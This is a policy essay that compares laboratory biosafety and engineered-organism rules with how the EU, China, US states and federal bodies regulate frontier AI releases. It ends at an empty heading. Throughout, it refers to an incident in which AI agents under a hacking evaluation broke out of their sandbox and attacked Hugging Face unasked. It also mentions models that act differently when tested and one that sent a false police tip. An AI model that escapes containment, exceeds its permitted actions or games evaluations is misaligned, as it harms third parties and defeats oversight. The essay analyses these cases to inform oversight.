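Governments regulate dangerous microbes while they are still in the laboratory. American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and researchers often handle them on an open bench. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as *Salmonella*, and adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that could create a spray. Level 3 is for microbes such as tuberculosis bacteria, which can cause serious disease when inhaled. Staff handle them in cabinets, behind two sets of doors, and the ventilation draws air inward. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves attached to sealed cabinets.

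Under the EU's contained-use law, Directive 2009/41/EC, a laboratory working with genetically modified microbes must assess the risk of its work and place it in one of four classes, each with its own containment measures. If the right class is in doubt, the stricter measures apply unless the authority agrees that the evidence justifies weaker ones. The laboratory must notify the authority before it first uses a building for such work. It can then start the lowest-risk projects, but it needs written consent for the two most dangerous classes. It must also report accidents immediately.

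The US Federal Select Agent Program covers a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register with the government before possessing any of them, which involves FBI background checks and an inspection (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023, *Catching bugs*). The laboratory also needs plans for preventing theft, protecting staff and responding to accidents. Inspectors return at least every three years, often unannounced. Unlike the federal rules on gain-of-function research, the program also applies to laboratories that take no government money.

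By 2016, when roughly 300 organizations belonged to the program, it had suspended or revoked about ten registrations. This suggests that inspectors find real problems, but it doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. The program's reporting rules also produced the accident records that Lipsitch and Inglesby used to estimate the risk of a laboratory-made pandemic. The program's main weakness is that it relies on a list, so a newly engineered pathogen may not be covered even if it is more dangerous than anything listed. Canada, by contrast, also requires a license for risky research on new pathogens.

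Other American industries have similar rules, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reviewed for the AI safety organization Apollo Research:

| Activity before a product goes on sale | What the developer must do first |
|---|---|
| Possessing or using a listed pathogen or toxin | Register with the government and show that safety and security measures are in place |
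| Researching small quantities of a new chemical | Assess the health risks and tell everyone who may come into contact with it |
| Selling a new chemical in a limited trial | Show the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity and number of people exposed |
| Testing a new pesticide | Get an experimental permit from the EPA, using results from earlier toxicity tests |

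Researchers don't need government permission to work with small amounts of a new chemical, so these industries aren't a precedent for requiring approval before every experiment. Safety requirements get stricter as the material becomes more dangerous and more people are exposed to it.

### What a check before internal use would have to cover

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that this stage can last weeks or months before public release. Stix and colleagues want companies to test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities before staff can use them, restrict who gets access and let an independent board decide whether internal use may begin. These steps could catch some dangerous models, but they would not have prevented the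 attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test for dangerous abilities. The first signs of the problem appeared earlier, while OpenAI was training the models.

A developer can't test a model without running it, much as biologists can't observe a mirror bacterium without making one. No developer could therefore meet a requirement to prove a model safe before anyone ran it. Testers also have good reason to switch off some safeguards. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, and it would have learned very little from a model that refused to try.

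Biological rules mostly avoid this problem by requiring evidence about the laboratory. A team that registers to study Ebola has to show that it can contain the virus, not that the virus is safe. Similarly, before an AI developer lets a new model run commands, it could be required to show that the sandbox is secure, that a monitoring system is running and that somebody has the authority to stop the test.

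OpenAI had removed more protection than the test required. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. The testers could probably have used them and still measured hacking ability, because monitoring doesn't require a model to refuse anything. OpenAI estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since the estimate is for the monitors it had in August, after it had studied the attack.

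An alert also has to lead to action. Staff received one on June 27 but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule might have done more to prevent harm in June than another test of the model.

Restoring the other safeguards would have reduced the danger but not removed it. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made the models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. A hundredfold drop from 700 attackers would still leave seven, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to help hundreds of others.

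Containment is also harder to prove for a hacking test than for a virus, because a virus doesn't search for gaps in its containment. ExploitGym rewards a model for finding weaknesses in software, and the sandbox was itself software. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and still missed the flaws. For the most capable models, a stricter containment level could mean running such tests on machines with no connection to any other network. That would make testing slower and more expensive, and it wouldn't suit tests that need the live internet.

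Approving each model separately would be difficult, because developers change their internal models constantly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that fixed requirements may not keep up with systems that have no clear release dates. If regulators registered and inspected a developer's testing facilities, as the Select Agent Program does with laboratories, the developer wouldn't need to file a new application for every version. Inspectors could have asked why OpenAI's monitors didn't cover its most dangerous tests.

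Disclosure would be a lighter requirement. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards are in place and who oversees them. A periodic report could have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring beforehand, but it could not have stopped an attack that lasted less than three days.

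The rules would also need to cover more than the most capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false police tip, was a small model already on sale. Level 4 precautions would be excessive for a model like that, but a developer could at least monitor every agent it connects to real websites and reserve the strictest containment for models that can break into them.

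## What governments require before an AI model is released

Among the major AI powers, only China requires a company to pass set tests before it releases a chatbot to the public, and those tests mostly concern what the chatbot says. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to explain in writing why the risks are acceptable, but they can release a model without its approval. California requires disclosure, and New York soon will. The US federal government offers a voluntary review that developers have found hard to refuse. None of these governments keeps a frontier model off the market until an authority is satisfied that it is safe, as the EU does with genetically engineered maize.

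### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations), and the European Commission can add other models. Developers can estimate that number before training starts, so they usually know whether the rules will apply. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that such thresholds are flawed because more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power, and a little further training can make a model more dangerous without taking it above the threshold.

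Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in another way that it obeys the law.

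The Code's fourth commitment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Code of Practice Explorer*, covers the central decision of whether to go ahead with a model. The developer first writes down how much systemic risk it will accept. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Before putting the model on the market, the developer must also write a report for the Commission's AI Office, justifying the decision and describing the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This makes the report close to a safety case.

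In principle, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a company that can't tell whether its model meets the criteria shouldn't release it. But the company wrote the criteria, so it could set a lenient limit, meet it and send the AI Office an honest report. The Code calls for outside evaluators in most cases, but a developer can go ahead without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

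The Code also covers decisions about developing and using a model, so it can apply before public release. OpenAI signed it a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

The Code exempts a developer from its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption resembles the marginal-risk test for open models. It makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. But it will cover more powerful models as open ones improve.

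The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests, order a developer to fix problems and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 29. In some of them, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release.

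The Commission can also evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), but developers don't need its approval to launch once they have filed their report. To intervene before a launch, the Commission would have to notice a problem and act quickly, and its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

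A separate part of the AI Act is closer to ordinary product approval. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or medical devices, will have to show that their systems meet set requirements before sale. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

### China

China's rules, in effect since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice this includes nearly every public chatbot in mainland China, even small ones. The requirement depends on the service and its audience rather than the model's size, so a company can use even a powerful model internally without filing.

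A technical standard, first issued in 2024, lists 31 risks. They include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, breaches of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard also sets pass marks:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
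| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last row is unusual because a Chinese chatbot can fail by refusing too often, while most rules for AI penalize a model only for doing too much. Many of the questions the chatbot should answer are about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid those subjects altogether.

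These tests can catch common faults but not rare ones. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, or after answering 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused. Even a perfect score on 300 questions is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. That rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers but is far too high for instructions on making a virus more contagious. The 2024 version told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but set no pass mark for these.

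The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. It sends the results to a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, and officials test the model with their own questions before the national office completes the filing. Chinese law calls this a filing, not a license, but it works like prior approval because a company can't launch until it is complete. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. After launch, companies must act on illegal content and report it, and the authorities can suspend a service.

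China therefore sets a high bar on who decides and who carries the burden of proof, but a low one on evidence about catastrophic harm. The rules also leave a gap that matters to other countries, because they cover services for the public in mainland China and may not apply to a company that only publishes weights or sells access abroad. A company like Moonshot, which also runs a chatbot in China, still needs a filing for the chatbot. But that filing mostly tests whether the service suits a Chinese audience, and reveals little about what a hacker overseas could do with the weights.

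### California and New York

SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, would have gone further than the state's current law. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and, later, to undergo yearly outside audits. Developers wouldn't have needed permission to release a model, but the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a dangerous one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

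A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

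SB 53 sets no limit on risk. A developer could publish a framework that allows it to release models that might help amateurs make biological weapons, report truthfully that its new model might do so, and release it the same day. The state would have no power under SB 53 to stop the release. Customers, journalists and legislators would at least know about the risk, and a company might hesitate to publish such a statement.

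New York removed a similar power from its RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and their amendments removed the prohibition. The final act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

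Both states considered asking courts to judge whether a release was unreasonably risky, but settled for requiring companies to disclose their own judgment. Disclosure is cheaper and doesn't require officials to understand a new model better than its developer does. However, it depends on people outside the company being able to act on what they read.

### The federal executive order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) requires no license but offers a voluntary review of up to 30 days for models above a classified threshold of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is above that threshold. If so, the developer and the government jointly choose which trusted partners get early access.

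The Congressional Research Service lists three ways a pre-release review could fail: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to reveal the dangers. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems would create a target for hackers.

De Mooy accepts that the government should review models with advanced hacking skills before release, but objects to how it conducts those reviews. In August the White House said it would keep its framework secret. It had also reportedly told CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to stop publishing its assessments, though the center has since released one on a Chinese model. De Mooy thinks the system depends on government pressure and on developers' belief that resisting would be worse for them than complying. That belief is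 reasonable after the directive that took Claude Fable offline. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR had noted fears that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

Officials have a reason for some secrecy. If they published the exact hacking tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn what American agencies worry about. De Mooy responds that the government has long published a simple threshold for encryption exports, the length of the key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could similarly publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. China already publishes most of its pass marks for chatbots.

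De Mooy also wants the government to give written reasons for each decision, allow appeals and publish how many models it reviews. Under this proposal, if the review period ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Like the 1938 drug law, this rule would protect developers from indefinite delay, but it would also let a badly staffed agency approve models by default.

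Officially, the government loses if its tests are inconclusive, but the limited release of GPT-5.6 showed that in practice the developer sometimes does.

### Proposals for a power to block releases

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving the government legal power to block the release of dangerous AI models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that disclosure laws had been right when nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take, but that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules. He compared his proposal to the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them. A qualified third party would have to test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model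 only if it presented unacceptable risks in one of those four areas, and there would be protections against political favoritism.

Amodei leaves open whether a government agency or licensed private organizations would do the testing. Private testing carries a risk already seen in aviation. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work, and after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found serious failures in the agency's supervision of those employees. An independent evaluator would be less dependent on the developer than an employee is, but could still be influenced by wanting to keep the developer as a client.

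The proposal is also unclear about who has the burden of proof. Amodei writes that the government should block models that fail to meet high safety standards, which would mean blocking a model if its tests were inconclusive. But his more detailed version lets the government act if it determines that the risks are unacceptable, which suggests that officials would have to show that the model is dangerous. Aircraft makers have to prove that their designs meet the standards, so if AI developers didn't have to do the same, the system would be much weaker than the aircraft certification Amodei compares it to.

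Several bills in Congress contain parts of this plan. The oldest, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that released a model without taking part could owe at least $1 million a day. The bill would require testing but sets no pass mark. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules. In September 2026 the two senators demanded a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

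A bill from Senator Mark Warner and two fellow Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, would give the government 45 days' access to advanced models before release (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

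Cruz had been negotiating a different bill with Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, which would be the clearest power over releases in any American AI law. Officials could act quickly, but the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, which Anthropic did not have time to do when it got its order in June.

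The senators had not agreed on who should run the tests or how much power the government should have. Warner told Reuters (*'I'm not a doomer'*) that much of the bill dealt with reporting after an incident, but that Congress should be trying to prevent one. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would therefore cover work inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began. But the secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was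 imminent, so a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a pandemic within ten years might not qualify, even though the expected number of deaths would be very large.

Other members of Congress would rather regulate AI systems after release or ban the most dangerous ones. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would make developers keep a working "kill switch" that could shut a system down or cut off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A developer could do this for a model on its own servers, but not for a model whose weights it has published. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want victims to be able to sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, which their bill defines partly by whether a system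 can keep running when a person tries to shut it down. They would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

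The companies agreed to four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and makes sure the models don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

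The second layer could help, because a team responsible for checking the monitoring should have noticed that OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The accord also applies during training, before any public release.

Its weakness is that it doesn't make a release depend on any of these checks. If an auditor concluded that a company's monitoring had failed, the company could still launch its next model while the board committee considered the report. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose an auditor and agree on a narrow set of questions.

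The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the six companies agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a first board committee review by then. No deadline requires the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could meet every December deadline by signing contracts and publishing a plan.

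The accord could still lead to a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If the audits go ahead, legislators will be able to see which questions auditors can answer and which companies resist being audited.

### What the new Congress may change

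Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to persuade at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law that blocks AI model releases will therefore probably need either Trump's consent or the support of many Republicans.

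Democrats' leading ideas are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, but the party hasn't settled on a single bill (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, who blocked Senator Mark Warner's proposal, has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

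Members of Congress also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state ones. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting her bill to override only weaker state laws, but that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. If Congress replaced state laws with a weaker national rule, it could lower safety requirements in California and New York while appearing to raise them in other states.

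For now, these are the requirements in force or about to take effect:

| Regime | What triggers it | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | Main evidence | Who decides on release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | The developer, under limits it sets itself | Model tests and a written justification | Developer | Commission can order fixes, restrict the model and impose fines |
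| China | A public service that could influence opinion | The developer | Samples of data and answers, with pass marks | Cyberspace Administration | Authorities can suspend the service |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The state, which can't stop the release | The developer's published framework and report | Developer | Incident reports and fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | The state, which can't stop the release | The developer's published framework | Developer | Faster incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations |
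| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of hacking ability | Officially the government, in practice sometimes the developer | Up to 30 days of government access | Officially the developer | No power to withdraw a model |
| White House Accord | A company chooses to sign | The public, since the company may release anyway | Internal checks and an outside audit | Developer | A board committee follows up on problems |

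## How AI models and engineered organisms compare

The EU is stricter with engineered maize than with frontier AI models. That difference would make sense if the models were less dangerous or easier to control. Some are, but this depends so heavily on how a company releases a model that the hosted and open-weight versions need separate columns.

| Property | Engineered crop | Gene drive | Drug | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
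|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads without help | A little, through pollen and seed | Yes, by design | No | No, though agents have escaped tests | No, but copying is almost free |
| Recall or repair | Partly, over several seasons | Hardly | Unsold stock, but not doses taken | In minutes | Never |
| Testing for harm beforehand | Good for known hazards such as allergens | Good in cages, poor for wild populations | Good for common side effects, poor for rare ones | Fast but incomplete | Fast but incomplete, and later changes can make the results obsolete |
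| Adapting it to do harm | Very hard | Takes a skilled laboratory | Takes a chemist, apart from simple abuse | Takes a jailbreak or stolen weights | Can cost a few hundred dollars |
| Time to the next version | More than 10 years | Years | About 10 years | Months | Months |
| Who can make one | Seed companies and some universities | A few specialist laboratories | Many drug companies | A few companies at the frontier | A few companies, but far more people can alter one |
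| Who benefits | Farmers and people who buy food | Everyone at risk of the disease | Patients who take it | Anyone with an account | Anyone who can buy or rent the hardware |

### Spread and recall

A gene drive spreads through a wild population by itself, while a published model spreads only when somebody copies it, though copying is easy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out, with nuclear fission, which takes rare materials and complex infrastructure. Most stray maize dies out over the winter, but a model file can sit on a hard drive for years until someone finds a way to make it more dangerous.

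An AI model that doesn't spread could still help people make something that does. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues apply decades of experience with risky biology to AI models trained on biological data. They want testers to look first for abilities that could help cause a pandemic in people, animals or plants. Toxins and non-contagious germs can also kill many people, but the harm doesn't keep spreading. On the ability to spread alone, AI needs a higher bar only where a model could help create something contagious.

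*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes AI as a technology that "can misuse itself", a danger that crops and drugs don't pose. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an example, since nobody had asked the agents to break in. The agents ran code on another company's servers, which is still well short of a model copying its own weights there and running indefinitely. If models become able to do that, developers will no longer be able to count on switching them off.

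For now, developers can usually shut down or fix a hosted model after release, and this is the best reason to set a lower bar for hosted models than for engineered organisms. Anthropic shut down Claude Fable within five hours of receiving a government order and brought it back with a new safeguard less than three weeks later. No seed company can repair maize that is already growing in a field. But a shutdown doesn't take back instructions that a user has already copied, and it comes too late if nobody notices the problem. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were responsible. And if someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer can't shut down or fix the stolen copy, much as with an open-weight model.

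Open-weight models can't be recalled after release, so a dangerous one should face a higher safety bar than a crop. But being impossible to recall doesn't in itself make a model harmful. GPT-2 has been beyond recall since 2019 and has caused no known serious harm.

### Testing and adaptation

The bioethicist Alta Charo, a former adviser to the FDA, distinguishes a hazard, which is something that can go wrong, from a risk, which also depends on how likely it is to cause harm in a particular use (Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz, *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Microsoft podcast). Changing the wrong gene is a hazard of all gene editing, but the risk is much greater in a patient, who has to live with the mistake, than in a laboratory dish. Crop regulators know that farmers will plant a maize variety and that people or animals will eat it. A general-purpose AI model, however, has so many uses that its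 developer may identify a hazard without being able to estimate the risk.

Many biosecurity rules rely on lists of dangerous pathogens, which are clear and easy to follow. Pannu and colleagues think such lists are useful for controlling who may possess a pathogen but poor for testing AI, because they miss new threats and can create a false sense of security. They recommend testing what a model can do instead. A model might refuse every question about smallpox and anthrax, yet be able to redesign an obscure virus so that it evades immunity. When they wrote, researchers had fully demonstrated only one of the abilities they gave as examples, designing viral variants that evade immunity. They also found that the industry had no common approach to testing models trained on biological sequences, and that no outside assessment of these models' biosecurity risks had been published.

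In some ways, AI is easier to test than an organism. OpenAI could train gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and measure the result, whereas nobody could ethically infect volunteers with an enhanced flu virus. Testers can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. But some models can tell a test from real use and might behave differently during the test, which isn't a concern with a soybean in a field trial. So it's reasonable to demand more tests from AI developers than from crop developers, because AI tests are quick and passing them is weaker evidence of safety.

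Test results also become outdated when someone alters the model. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model trained on genomes. As a precaution, its developers left out viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. Within a few weeks, other scientists trained it further on data from such viruses. Farmers can't alter engineered seed in a similar way, so adaptability calls for a higher bar for open-weight models. It matters less for hosted models, whose developers can watch for jailbreaks and control further training.

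In *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, Yusoff argues that laws written for finished products don't suit a technology that keeps changing. The article compares the EU's AI Act with Australia's Gene Technology Act, which prohibits making, breeding, supplying or even possessing an engineered organism unless the law permits it. The Australian law therefore covers research long before there is a product to sell. Yusoff thinks AI in health care needs similarly broad coverage, because several companies may alter a system before it reaches a patient, and each can change the risk. Such coverage works for a hospital system whose suppliers the regulator can identify, but it would be much harder to enforce against people who download a model and alter it at home.

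An AI model may be more like gene editing, a technique with many uses, than like an engineered organism. Charo says of the American system that "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing." Daniel Kluttz, who oversees high-risk uses of AI at Microsoft, welcomed this approach because most AI systems also have many uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) identify the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses as a key debate in frontier AI policy. But a capable model might explain which gene to change or how to grow a virus, which a gene-editing kit doesn't do. Rules about uses also do little to stop criminals, because they won't apply for permission.

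### Speed, makers and benefits

A three-month safety review would add about 1.5% to the 16.5 years that one survey found it took to bring a new crop trait to market. If an AI model is out of date after ten months, the same review would take up 30% of its useful life. A slow review is therefore a much greater burden for AI, which is a reason to make reviews fast or to exempt minor updates.

But the rapid replacement of AI models also gives regulators less time to learn from each one. The National Academies could review 20 years of experience with engineered crops, while a model may leave the market before anyone notices a slow or subtle harm. The next model has new abilities and no record of its own. Rapid replacement is therefore a reason to shorten reviews without accepting weaker evidence.

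A strict safety bar can achieve more when fewer people are able to make the product. Only a few companies can train frontier models, so regulators could supervise them all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes tracking advanced AI chips, which is feasible largely because their manufacture is complex and concentrated. A high bar is therefore easier to enforce for frontier models than for gene editing, which Charo expects to reach junior high school laboratories. But this advantage is temporary, because the best open models reach a given level of general ability a few months after the closed ones.

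Smaller biological models are harder to supervise, and many of their developers work at universities. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training took more than 10²³ operations, one hundredth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. Pannu and colleagues report that developers have since passed that mark, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research. A rule that covers only the largest models could miss a smaller one that is better at designing viruses.

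The benefits of AI are unusually broad, since one model can help programmers, doctors and students. That is a reason for a lower bar, because a delay withholds those benefits from many people. Australia's gene technology regulator doesn't consider benefits at any stage of its risk analysis, according to Yusoff. The same rule could block a general-purpose AI model with small risks and enormous benefits.

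But with AI, as with gene drives, the people who benefit aren't always the ones at risk. AI developers can block a model's answers about pathogens and leave most of its other uses intact, while drug companies can't remove a pill's side effects so easily. The broad benefits of AI are therefore a good reason to release most of a model's abilities, but a much weaker reason to release the most dangerous ones.

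### Could AI developers hold back as biologists did?

Grace (2015) studied the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research for lessons about AI in *The Asilomar Conference*. Leading scientists had raised the alarm themselves, the field was small, and there was little commercial pressure. Most researchers later had to follow the Asilomar guidelines because they depended on NIH money. On the last night of the conference, a law professor frightened the scientists by explaining who might be liable if someone got hurt, and many also wanted to avoid outside regulation. The risks were speculative, but scientists could already do the experiments with the equipment they had.

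AI now meets some of these conditions. Few companies work at the frontier, lawsuits and the new Congress have made liability and regulation real threats, and the attack on Hugging Face has made one danger concrete. But AI companies raise their own money, so no public funder has the influence over them that the NIH had over biologists, and they would lose sales during a pause. In 2023, technology leaders proposed a moratorium on the most powerful AI models. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* notes that development sped up instead, and that one signatory started an AI company.

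Rivalry between countries makes restraint harder still. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a government that holds back alone is exposed to a rival's progress. Both can gain if both hold back, but each must be able to respond in time if it discovers the other has secretly continued. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, think mirror bacteria are easier to prevent than nuclear weapons were, because nobody has made them and they offer few benefits. On both counts, AI is closer to nuclear weapons. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest $500 million to $1 billion could speed up the creation of mirror bacteria. AI companies already spend similar amounts on training a single model, so the main difference is that they expect to profit from it.

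People who cite the Asilomar precedent should also acknowledge Grace's conclusion that the dangers the scientists feared turned out to be close to nonexistent. The pause shows that researchers can stop, but not that they can judge well when they need to. Three prominent scientists of the time, including Paul Berg, observed that their colleagues tended to consider their own experiments safe but accepted that other people's might not be. That is a good reason not to let AI developers be the only judges of their own models.

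### Why openness works for software

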